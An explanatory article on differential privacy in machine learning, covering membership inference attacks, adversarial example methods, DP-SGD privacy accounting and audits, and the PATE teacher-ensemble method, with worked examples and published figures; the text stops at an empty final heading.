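# Differential privacy and PATE: what they protect in training data, and why they do not protect a model from adversarial inputs

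## Two attacks on a model: learning its training data and altering its inputs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Machine learning engineers achieve it mainly in two ways. DP-SGD adds random noise at every step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) trains several models on separate parts of the private data and uses their votes, with noise added, to label data for a new model. Both methods protect the records in a training set, but neither guarantees that the finished model will correctly classify an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

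The two attacks concern different stages of machine learning, training and prediction. A classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs by what they show, is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm tunes the parameters on a collection of inputs with known answers. During prediction, the parameters stay fixed and the model assigns classes to new inputs. One attacker tries to find out what was in the training data, usually with access only to the finished model. This can harm the people whose records were used for training. Another attacker alters an input to make the model misclassify it, harming whoever relies on the prediction.

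Attackers also differ in their access to the model. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "black-box" attackers, who can run the model on inputs of their choice, from "white-box" attackers, who can inspect its internals. White-box access is more dangerous because anyone who has the model's parameters can also run it.

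### Membership inference

The most basic attack on training data is membership inference, in which an attacker with a record and access to a trained model tries to tell whether the record was in the training set. If the training set consists of patients with a certain disease, correctly identifying someone's record as part of it reveals their diagnosis. Attackers can also try to extract whole records from a model, but Abadi and colleagues concentrate on membership tests because they judge extraction to be intuitively harder.

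*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must then say whether the record came from the training set. The simplest strategy uses the model's loss, a number that measures how far its prediction is from the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker answers "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold.

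The measured success of the loss attack depends heavily on the metric. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest of membership. It could recognize non-members but could not reliably identify members. Average accuracy can also understate the harm an attack does. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user, but only the first is a serious breach.

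For this reason, researchers now report two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Loosening the attacker's threshold can raise both rates, so researchers usually compare attacks by their true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *DIME* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, uses the true-positive rate at the most permissive threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%, where blind guessing would score 1%.

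By this measure, the better attacks account for how hard each record is. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), uses many "shadow" models, half trained with the record in question and half without it. The attacker fits one bell curve to the rescaled confidence of the models that had the record and another to that of the models that did not, then checks which curve better matches the target model's confidence. With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The plain loss attack found 0.0% on both. The gain was much smaller on a text model, where LiRA found 1.4% and the loss attack 0.1%. More recently, *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports true-positive rates over 25% better than those of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive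 rates.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that this way of scoring does not account for how rare members usually are in the population. If one person in a thousand was in the training set, and an attacker with LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates tests a million people, the attacker correctly identifies 84 of the 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 999 of the other 999,000 people. That is about twelve false accusations for every true one. Carlini and colleagues prefer the two rates because they do not depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. The rates are therefore a fair measure of leakage, but a poor guide to whether a particular accusation is correct.

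### Adversarial examples

The attacker at prediction time uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. If the model classifies an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that the model classifies differently. Often a person could not tell x′ from x.

Two measures of "nearby" are common. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation size, r, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and its value means little without the norm. On a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of r = 0.1 lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.1, which comes to an L2 length of 2.8. With an L2 limit of r = 1, the attacker could turn one pixel from black to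 white only by leaving all the others unchanged.

Four methods of finding adversarial examples recur in experiments on private models, and Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, use or describe them all. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by r in the harmful direction:

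x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the parameters, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM update with a smaller step, and after each step brings the input back within distance r of the original if it has moved farther away. PGD is slower than FGSM and usually a stronger attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an x′ that minimizes the squared L2 distance from x plus a penalty, with no fixed limit r. The penalty shrinks as the model's score for the attacker's chosen class overtakes its scores for the others, and a binary search sets the penalty's weight. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions, not its gradients. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and takes a random walk along the border between right and wrong answers, moving closer to the original image. This makes it a useful check on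 the other three attacks, because a model can look robust merely because its gradients have become useless to an attacker.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with the first attacker. Let M be a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output; if M is a training algorithm, the output is the finished model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

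Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices, not from assumptions about the data. When δ = 0, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8, so a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee.

An old survey technique for embarrassing questions illustrates the definition. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. Changing the true answer therefore changes the probability of either response by at most a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero.

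The second parameter, δ, allows for some failure and must be very small. An algorithm that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it exposes someone's data. Practitioners often set δ to 1/N^c with c greater than 1, which keeps it below 1/N (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*).

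Two consequences matter for trained models. The first, called post-processing, is that nothing anyone computes from the output weakens the guarantee, provided they don't go back to the private data. For any fixed function f, f(M(D)) falls in a given set exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that f maps there, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. A randomized f is a random choice among fixed functions, so the same bound holds. If the training algorithm is private, its owner can therefore publish the parameters or answer unlimited queries without weakening the guarantee, and the original bound still applies to a white-box attacker.

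The other consequence, group privacy, is less comfortable. If two datasets differ in k records, one can walk from one to the other through k neighbours and apply the inequality at each step. For k = 2 this gives a factor of e^(2ε) and an additive term of (1 + e^ε)δ. In general an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes, for a group of k records,

(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ)

The protection weakens quickly as one person contributes more records. If someone contributes ten photographs to a training set with ε = 1 per photograph, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to about 22,000. The protection therefore depends as much on what counts as one record as on the value of ε.

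### What the definition implies for membership inference

The limit on membership inference follows almost at once. Fix a record, let D be a dataset that contains it, and let D′ be the neighbour without it. However the attacker reasons, the attack ends in "member" or "not a member", so it marks out a set S of models for which the answer is "member". The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Put these into the definition and the result is

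true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states the bound in this form. The bound also covers attackers who make random choices, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. It holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the other records. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a related bound on the gap between the two rates, which holds even if the attacker chooses the dataset and the records under test.

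At a false-positive rate of 1% and with δ near zero, ε = 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 2.7% and ε = 2 at about 7.4%. At ε = 8 the right-hand side comes to about 2,980%, which is no limit at all. There is a companion inequality, which one gets by swapping the two datasets and looking at the answer "not a member":

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − false-positive rate − δ)

It hardly helps here, since it still allows 99.97% at ε = 8. The 2.7% figure for ε = 1 cannot be lowered in general either. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) derives the best possible test against a simple number released with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and that test reaches exactly 2.7%.

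However, a large ε does not show that a successful attack exists. An algorithm usually satisfies a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs, and a report that quotes only one leaves out the information in the rest. Gomez and colleagues examined a DP-SGD run from published work on image classification. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the full family limits the true-positive rate to 61%, while the single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow 99.95%. They add that a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The United States Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, a value that by itself rules out almost nothing. Terada and colleagues analyzed the guarantee from which the Bureau had derived this value and found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, it limits an attacker as much as a plain ε of about 4.25 would. That limit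 is still loose, since it allows a true-positive rate of about 70%.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to test the privacy accounting. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier with noise and attacked it, reaching a true-positive rate of 7.8% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The ratio of the two rates is 1.56, so the real ε is unlikely to be below ln 1.56, or about 0.44. The simplest accounting method put ε for the same model at 8,421, while a refined one put it at 10. Both figures are upper bounds on the same leakage, and the refined one is tighter. Such tests are valid only if members and non-members come from the same population. If every training image began with a black pixel and every non-member image with a white one, an attacker could tell them apart perfectly without using the model.

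### What differential privacy leaves in the open

Differential privacy hides less about training data than its name may suggest. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may raise his premiums as a result. He is worse off, and the insurer has learned more about him, but the study has not violated his differential privacy because it would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Differential privacy limits the effect of taking part in the study, but not what others can infer about a person from facts that hold for the whole population. Limiting those inferences too would make the study worthless.

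A trained model that has learned a strong link between a visible trait and a private one also lets its users guess the private trait of people who were never in the training set. Abadi and colleagues say that DP-SGD and PATE do not address the question "what can Big Brother infer about me?" They also exclude the privacy of inputs that people submit at prediction time, and point to cryptography for protecting those.

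Papers on privacy use ε for the privacy parameter, while papers on adversarial examples use it for the perturbation size. Papers that cover both subjects often keep both uses, which can confuse readers. Boenisch and colleagues use the same letter for both quantities. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) distinguishes them only by typeface, with a script capital for privacy and an ordinary ε for the attack. In its results for PGD, "ε = 0.3" means that the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a large change, but a privacy parameter of 0.3 would be a strict guarantee. Using ε for privacy and r for the size of an attack avoids the confusion.

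## What noisy gradient descent proves about training records

Unlike ordinary training, DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the model in a single step and adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size. The rest of the privacy proof adds up the privacy loss over the thousands of steps in a training run.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of records, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the model's parameters θ, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD works with the gradient of each record separately. Let N be the number of training records, q the probability of sampling a record, C the clipping norm, σ the noise multiplier and η the learning rate. One step runs as follows:

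1. Put each record into the batch independently with probability q.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss.
3. Clip the gradient to ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). This shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
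5. Divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, qN, multiply by η, and subtract the result from θ.

For example, a model might have two parameters, with N = 400, q = 0.01, C = 1 and σ = 1. The expected batch size is 4, but this batch has three records, with gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5). The first has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, 0.3). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.8, 1.2), and dividing by the expected batch size gives (0.2, 0.3). With η = 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.02, −0.03).

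Without the first record, the sum before noise would have been (0.6, −0.5). The two sums differ by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. This equals C, the most that any record can change the sum. Without clipping, this record would have changed it by 5, and another might have changed it by 5,000. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, show why no fixed amount of noise could hide unlimited contributions. If the noise has standard deviation s, one dataset can contain an entry of 2s where its neighbour has −2s, and the sign of the noisy sum then usually reveals which dataset it came from.

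Once clipping has set the limit, the noise can match it. Consider an observer who knows everything about the step except the noise and whether one particular record was in the batch. The observer must tell apart two bell curves of standard deviation σC whose centres are at most C apart. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is at most 1/σ. C cancels out, so the privacy of a step depends on the noise multiplier and not on the clipping norm. The best possible test has

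true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + 1/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is 9.2% for σ = 1 and 1.7% for σ = 5. Bell-curve noise cannot achieve δ = 0, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. The small δ covers those rare, revealing draws.

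Random sampling strengthens the protection. With q = 0.01, any given record is missing from 99% of batches, and a step that did not use the record reveals nothing about it. For σ = 1, the true-positive rate in a single step falls from 9.2% to 0.01 × 9.2% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.08%, compared with 1% for blind guessing. This gain depends on keeping secret which records are in each batch.

### Adding up the steps

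Under differential privacy's composition rule, a series of private computations is itself private, even if each one depends on earlier results. The simplest version of the rule adds up the ε and δ values, which gives very weak guarantees for neural networks. Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps with σ = 5 and uses every record in every step. At δ = 10⁻⁹, each step has an ε of about 1.3, so the simple rule gives the whole run an ε of about 13,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

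Simple addition is so loose because it assumes that every step goes as badly as possible. In reality, the noise sometimes makes a record look present and sometimes absent, and much of this evidence cancels out. A privacy accountant is a program that keeps track of the likely evidence more carefully. A common kind uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

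D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(ω)/Q(ω))^(α−1)]

Here P and Q are the distributions of the output ω on two neighbouring datasets, and E is the average over outputs drawn from P. The number α, which must exceed 1, sets how much weight rare but revealing outputs get. For one step without sampling, the divergence is at most α/(2σ²). The divergences of successive steps add up, and a total of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

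ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The accountant computes ε for many values of α and reports the smallest. In the example, ρ is 10,000 · α/50, or 200α. The smallest ε is about 296, at α ≈ 1.24, compared with 13,000 from simple addition.

Sampling lowers ε much further. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang proved in 2019 that a sampled step has a divergence of at most 2q²α/σ² when q is below 1/5, σ is above 4 and α is not too large. With q = 0.01 and the same noise in each step as before, the total over 10,000 steps is at most 0.08α. The best α is then 13, which gives an ε of 2.0. The total is this small because the bound for each step shrinks with the square of q. ε also grows slowly with the length of training, so an engineer needs only about twice the noise to keep it fixed over four times as many steps.

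Newer accountants compute the distribution of the evidence numerically. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that these sometimes give a smaller ε than the Rényi method, but without an explicit formula. The paper also describes how many engineers shuffle the dataset and split it into equal-sized batches, which is faster in practice, and then report the ε for independent sampling. The proof does not cover this shortcut.

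The composition proof covers an observer who sees the parameters after every step and knows every record except the one being protected. It also covers an observer who chooses the gradient that this record contributes, because the proof relies only on the gradient's clipped length. Most developers release only the final model. The same ε holds for that model by post-processing, but the actual leakage may be much smaller. For models with a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, a direct analysis of the final model can prove a stronger guarantee. Nasr and colleagues knew of no such method for deep networks in general.

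### Audits: measuring leakage from below

An accountant gives an upper limit on leakage. An audit gives a lower limit, by attacking the training algorithm and measuring how well the attack works. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and tries to tell which are which. With FP and FN for the attack's false-positive and false-negative rates, the two inequalities that limit membership inference rearrange to

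ε ≥ max( ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN), ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP) )

To allow for luck, auditors replace both rates with the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Confirming a large ε therefore takes many trials. Nasr and colleagues calculate that even if an attack succeeded in all of 1,000 trials, it could show only that ε is at least 5.60.

Their 2021 study ran audits with six attackers, each given more power than the last, to find out which of the observer's powers matter. The weakest could only query the final model about an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 4, it flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it, which supports a lower bound on ε of only 0.31. Planting a record designed to be conspicuous helped the attacker, but also seeing the model after every step added little. On a dataset of shopping records with a proved ε of 2, an attacker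 who could do both achieved a lower bound of 0.25, and one who could also change the planted record during training achieved 0.37.

The strongest attacker chose the record's gradient and the whole dataset. Nasr and colleagues gave every other record the label the untrained model already predicted, so that those records had almost no gradient, and set the learning rate to zero so that the model would not change. That left only the planted gradient and the noise. The attack demonstrated an ε of 3.6, close to the proved upper limit of 4. This training setup is unrealistic, but DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any dataset and any learning rate. Better mathematics alone therefore cannot lower ε much further for the observer in the proof, and any large improvement has to come from assuming an observer with fewer powers.

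Reports of later audits seem to disagree about how close attacks come to the proved limit. Modi and colleagues cite several audits that came within about 30% of it, including some that used only the final model. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a survey, concludes that audits of DP-SGD are still far from being both efficient and tight, even with powerful attackers.

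Statistical shortcuts explain part of the difference. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a proved ε of 10. Half of the training sets contained a blank image as a "canary", a record planted for the attack to detect. Following the field's usual methods, they chose the attack's threshold on the same models they used to score it, and assumed that the error rates follow the curve for bell-shaped noise. This audit gave a lower bound of 4.01, which is not formally valid. When they chose the threshold on separate models and dropped the assumption, they got a valid bound of between 0.13 and 1.16, depending on how they split the models.

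The choice of canary also affects the bound. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 10 and the usual methods, a mislabelled photograph gave a lower bound on ε of 0.47, while a canary built along the direction in which the training images vary least gave 2.93.

Modi and colleagues also lowered the audit figure without changing the proved ε of 10. In each pass through the data, their version of DP-SGD discards the five records in each class with the largest gradient scores. A record's score depends only on that record and the current, already private model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after the discarding and the proof still holds. For the blank image on MNIST, the audited bound dropped from 4.01 to 0.09, and test accuracy fell by only 0.75 percentage points. But the filter increased the measured leakage when an attacker could plant gradients directly. The researchers planted 500 gradients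 in one direction and 600 smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the lower bound for all the planted gradients together from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the proved ε, which applies to a single record. A low audit figure is therefore evidence about the attacks the auditor tried, and a developer cannot use it in place of the proved ε.

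Much recent work tries to reduce the computation that audits need. One approach creates many canaries, randomly decides whether to include each one in a single training run, and then guesses which were included. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves on this by modelling the attack's overall score as a bell curve. For an attacker who sees inside the training process, the method gets tighter bounds from 100 canaries than earlier one-run audits get from nearly 2,500, and it detects mistakes in DP-SGD code that those audits miss. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a test that updates its result as observations come in. It detects non-private training within 2,500 observations, but at an ε of 2.75 its lower bound grows slowly.

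*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) audits language models fine-tuned (trained further) on private text. It scores each canary by how much more likely its first 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) became during fine-tuning. It also counts the canaries whose last ten tokens the model can complete, and subtracts the number of successes on canaries the model never saw.

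### The 2026 correction for averaged gradients

The standard proof analyzes the noisy sum from step 4, before the division in step 5. That division is not harmless post-processing, because the divisor, the expected batch size qN, depends on the number of private records. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*.

Suppose one dataset has N records and its neighbour has one more. After division by the expected batch size, the noise has a standard deviation of σC/(qN) for the first and σC/(q(N + 1)) for the second. This difference is almost impossible to detect from a single coordinate, but the division scales the noise in every coordinate by the same factor, so an observer can combine them. With a million parameters, an observer who can subtract the other records' gradients can measure the standard deviation to within about 0.07%, while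 going from 1,000 records to 1,001 changes it by 0.1%. A single update can therefore hint that the extra record exists, even if that record was not in the batch.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of fixed size, their guarantee for division by the expected batch size weakens towards no protection as the number of parameters grows. Their analysis is exact when q = 1, so a step's actual leakage can exceed the old limit. For smaller q, they show only that the old proof does not apply and that the best guarantee they can derive is weaker than the old one.

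Some implementations divide by the actual batch size instead. The divisor then differs only when the extra record is in the batch, so the problem is worst when q is large. For a training set the size of MNIST (60,000 images), the new guarantee for this variant stays close to the old one. Implementations that divide by the expected size have noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed.

Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training, divide by qN rounded down to a whole number. When that number is the same for both neighbours, as it usually is, the division is post-processing and the old guarantee holds. With q = 0.005, adding a record changes the rounded number at only one dataset size in every 200.

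The experimental evidence is narrower than the theory. Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods and found that all four leaked more than the old limit allows. However, each audit covered only a single training step on two neighbouring datasets of four and five records, because the computation their test needs rises steeply with dataset size. An earlier audit of Opacus by Cebere and others similarly found leakage of about 2.5 against a claimed ε of 1.2 on small datasets, but no excess on large ones. Neither study demonstrated a violation over a full training run on a dataset of realistic size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a total built from unsound steps still lacks a valid proof.

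One fix is to divide by a fixed public number chosen without reference to the private data. The division is then post-processing, so the original guarantee still applies. Another is to define neighbours as datasets that differ by replacing one record. Both datasets then have the same N, but the sum can change by 2C, so the same guarantee requires twice the noise. Published ε values should be rechecked if the programmer divided by a number computed from the private dataset and defined neighbours by adding or removing a record. Modi and colleagues' algorithm does both, so their proved ε of 10 holds only if the size of the dataset counts as public.

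### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The noise keeps the model from learning some of what it otherwise would. Each coordinate gets noise of standard deviation σC, so in a model with n parameters the noise vector has a length of about σC√n. With a million parameters and σ = 1, that is 1,000C. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can reach that length only if they all point in the same direction, which real gradients don't. Larger batches and fewer trainable parameters both help.

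On easy tasks, differential privacy lowers accuracy only slightly. Modi and colleagues' models classified 97.4% of MNIST test digits correctly at ε = 2 and 98.6% at ε = 10. On CIFAR-10, an image network trained from scratch reached 52.5% at ε = 2, 61.8% at ε = 4 and 71.4% at ε = 10. They did not aim for record accuracy, and used smaller batches than the best published methods to save computing time. They give over 99% as the best accuracy without privacy.

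Public data can recover most of the lost accuracy. Usually, an engineer first trains a network on public images without privacy protection, then uses DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private images. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects results from earlier papers, and some of those results appear below. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, and Google's JFT-300M contains about 300 million images.

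| Private task | Data used for pretraining | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 8 | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | images from a random process | 1 | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet without its labels | 2 | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | none | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M | 4 | 81.7% |

With ImageNet pretraining, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table is more accurate at ε = 1 than the model without pretraining is at ε = 8. But ε covers only the records in the private training set, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs were used for pretraining. The high scores also depend on public images that resemble the private ones. CIFAR-10 shows everyday animals and vehicles, which ImageNet covers well. A hospital with unusual scans might gain much less from pretraining.

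Published improvements to DP-SGD are not always reliable either. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 methods that had been presented as the best available. In the original settings, their results were consistent with all 11 papers. When they changed the dataset or the type of network, only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement. The papers behind the other four had weaknesses such as testing on few tasks or reporting a single training run. Single runs are especially risky in private training because the added noise makes accuracy vary between runs, so a lucky run can look like a new record. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend repeated runs and a statistical test of each method against its baseline. Repeating runs is slow, since one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary gradient descent.

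## What PATE proves about training records

DP-SGD limits a record's influence by clipping its gradient. PATE instead shows each record to only one of many models and releases only the results of their votes. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the method, which has three parts:

1. An engineer splits the private data into disjoint parts, or shards, and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers can be models of any kind, and their training needs no noise.
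2. The engineer collects public inputs that have no labels. For each one, the teachers vote on the class, and a program adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the class with the highest noisy count.
3. The engineer trains a "student" model on the public inputs, using the released classes as labels. The student can go to anyone, while the teachers stay secret.

Each private record sits in one shard, so changing it can affect only one teacher. The proof covers the worst case, in which that teacher votes differently on every input. Even then, only one vote on each input changes, which lowers one class's count by 1 and raises another's by 1. This limits the influence of a single record, as the clipping norm does in DP-SGD. The limit holds only for changes to the training data, since altering the input itself can change all the teachers' votes at once.

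The limit allows for any change in one teacher, so it also holds if someone replaces that teacher's entire shard. If ten photographs of one person all go into the same shard, the ten together get the same ε as a single photograph. Under DP-SGD, group privacy would multiply ε by ten. The engineer gets this benefit only by splitting the data by person, as *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes, because a random split could spread the photographs over ten teachers.

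### One vote with 250 teachers

Without noise, a close vote could expose a record. Suppose 250 teachers split 125–125 between two classes, and ties go to the first class. If one changed record moves one vote, the second class wins, and an observer who knows all the other records can detect the change. The 2016 voting rule prevents this by adding noise to each count:

label(x) = argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

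Here nⱼ(x) is the number of teachers that vote for class j on input x, and argmax picks the class with the largest total. Lap(1/γ) is an independent draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has an average size of 1/γ, so a smaller γ means more noise. Each released label is (2γ, 0)-differentially private, because a record can shift two counts and each shift contributes at most γ. The experiments used γ = 0.05, or noise of average size 20, which gives an ε of 0.1 per label. (The paper's experimental section says 0.05, but its own theorem gives 0.1.)

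Now suppose the teachers vote 180–70. With two classes and a lead of d votes, the noise makes the wrong class win with probability

(2 + γd) / (4e^(γd))

For d = 110, this probability is 0.77%. If one record changes and its teacher switches sides, the vote becomes 179–71 and the probability rises to 0.84%. The majority label therefore comes out 99.23% of the time with the original record and 99.16% with the changed one, so an observer who sees it learns almost nothing about which record was in the data. The minority label is better evidence because it is 1.09 times as likely after the change, but this ratio is still below the limit of e^0.1, about 1.105.

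A close vote reveals more than a lopsided one. At 126–124, the noise picks the minority class 47.5% of the time. If one vote moves and makes the count 125–125, the noise picks each class half the time. That change makes each label about 5% more or less likely, so every answer carries some evidence about whether the vote moved. At 180–70, only one answer in 130 does.

The privacy accountant can use this difference. Let p be an upper limit on the probability that noise changes the winner. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues prove a bound which, in terms of the Rényi divergence of order α, charges each label at most

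1/(α − 1) · ln[ (1 − p) · ((1 − p)/(1 − e^(2γ)p))^(α−1) + p · e^(2γ(α−1)) ]

The first term inside the logarithm covers the expected label, whose probability hardly changes. The second covers the unexpected labels, which count at the full rate of 2γ but are rare. As p approaches zero, so does the expression. At α = 9, the bound on privacy loss for the 180–70 vote is 0.0020, compared with 0.045 under a bound that ignores the votes. When the vote is too close for the formula to give a smaller bound, the one that ignores the votes applies.

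The savings add up because the same changed teacher can affect every label. For 100 labels on MNIST at δ = 10⁻⁵, a calculation that ignores the votes gives ε = 5.8, while one that uses them gives 2.04. For 1,000 labels at δ = 10⁻⁶, using the votes reduces ε from 26.6 to 8.19 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Adding teachers tends to increase the winning label's lead, which allows more noise. But each teacher then learns from fewer records, and with too many teachers none is accurate.

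### Asking first whether the teachers agree

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) made two changes to the voting rule. The first was to replace Laplace noise with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which produces fewer extreme values. If the winning class leads by six standard deviations of the noise, a given rival overtakes it in about one in 1,850 votes with Laplace noise and about one in 90,000 with Gaussian noise. The difference matters most when there are many classes, because each losing class has its own chance of overtaking the winner.

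They also let the ensemble decline to answer. Their rule, Confident-GNMax, has a threshold T and two noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂:

1. Add bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count. If the result is below T, give no label.
2. Otherwise, add fresh noise of standard deviation σ₂ to every count and release the class with the highest total.

The first step needs noise because a refusal to answer also reveals something about the votes. On MNIST, the researchers used T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these settings, a 180–70 vote passes the check 44.7% of the time. If changing the record makes the vote 179–71, it passes 44.4% of the time. When the vote passes, the wrong class wins 2.6% of the time before the change and 2.8% after.

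The check is not very selective at this noise level. A unanimous vote passes 63% of the time and a 126–124 vote 31%. The noise has to be large because the check adds to the privacy loss on every query, including those the ensemble declines to answer. Each check adds a Rényi privacy loss of α/(2σ₁²), or α/45,000, while an answer can add up to α/σ₂², or α/1,600. The ensemble therefore loses less privacy by checking every query and answering mainly when the teachers agree. It also loses little accuracy, because labels on which the teachers disagree are more likely to be wrong.

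A further, interactive variant also compares the votes with the student's own predictions and uses less of the privacy budget on inputs that the student already gets right. The researchers tested it on a set of printed characters with 150 classes, in which they estimate at least 10% of the labels were wrong. They trained 5,000 teachers on 65 million private images and set δ = 10⁻⁸. The student reached 72.4% accuracy at ε = 4.3 with the 2016 rule, 75.5% at ε = 2.03 with Confident-GNMax, and 73.2% at ε = 0.84 with the interactive variant. A model trained without privacy reached 82.2%.

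### Accuracy on MNIST and SVHN

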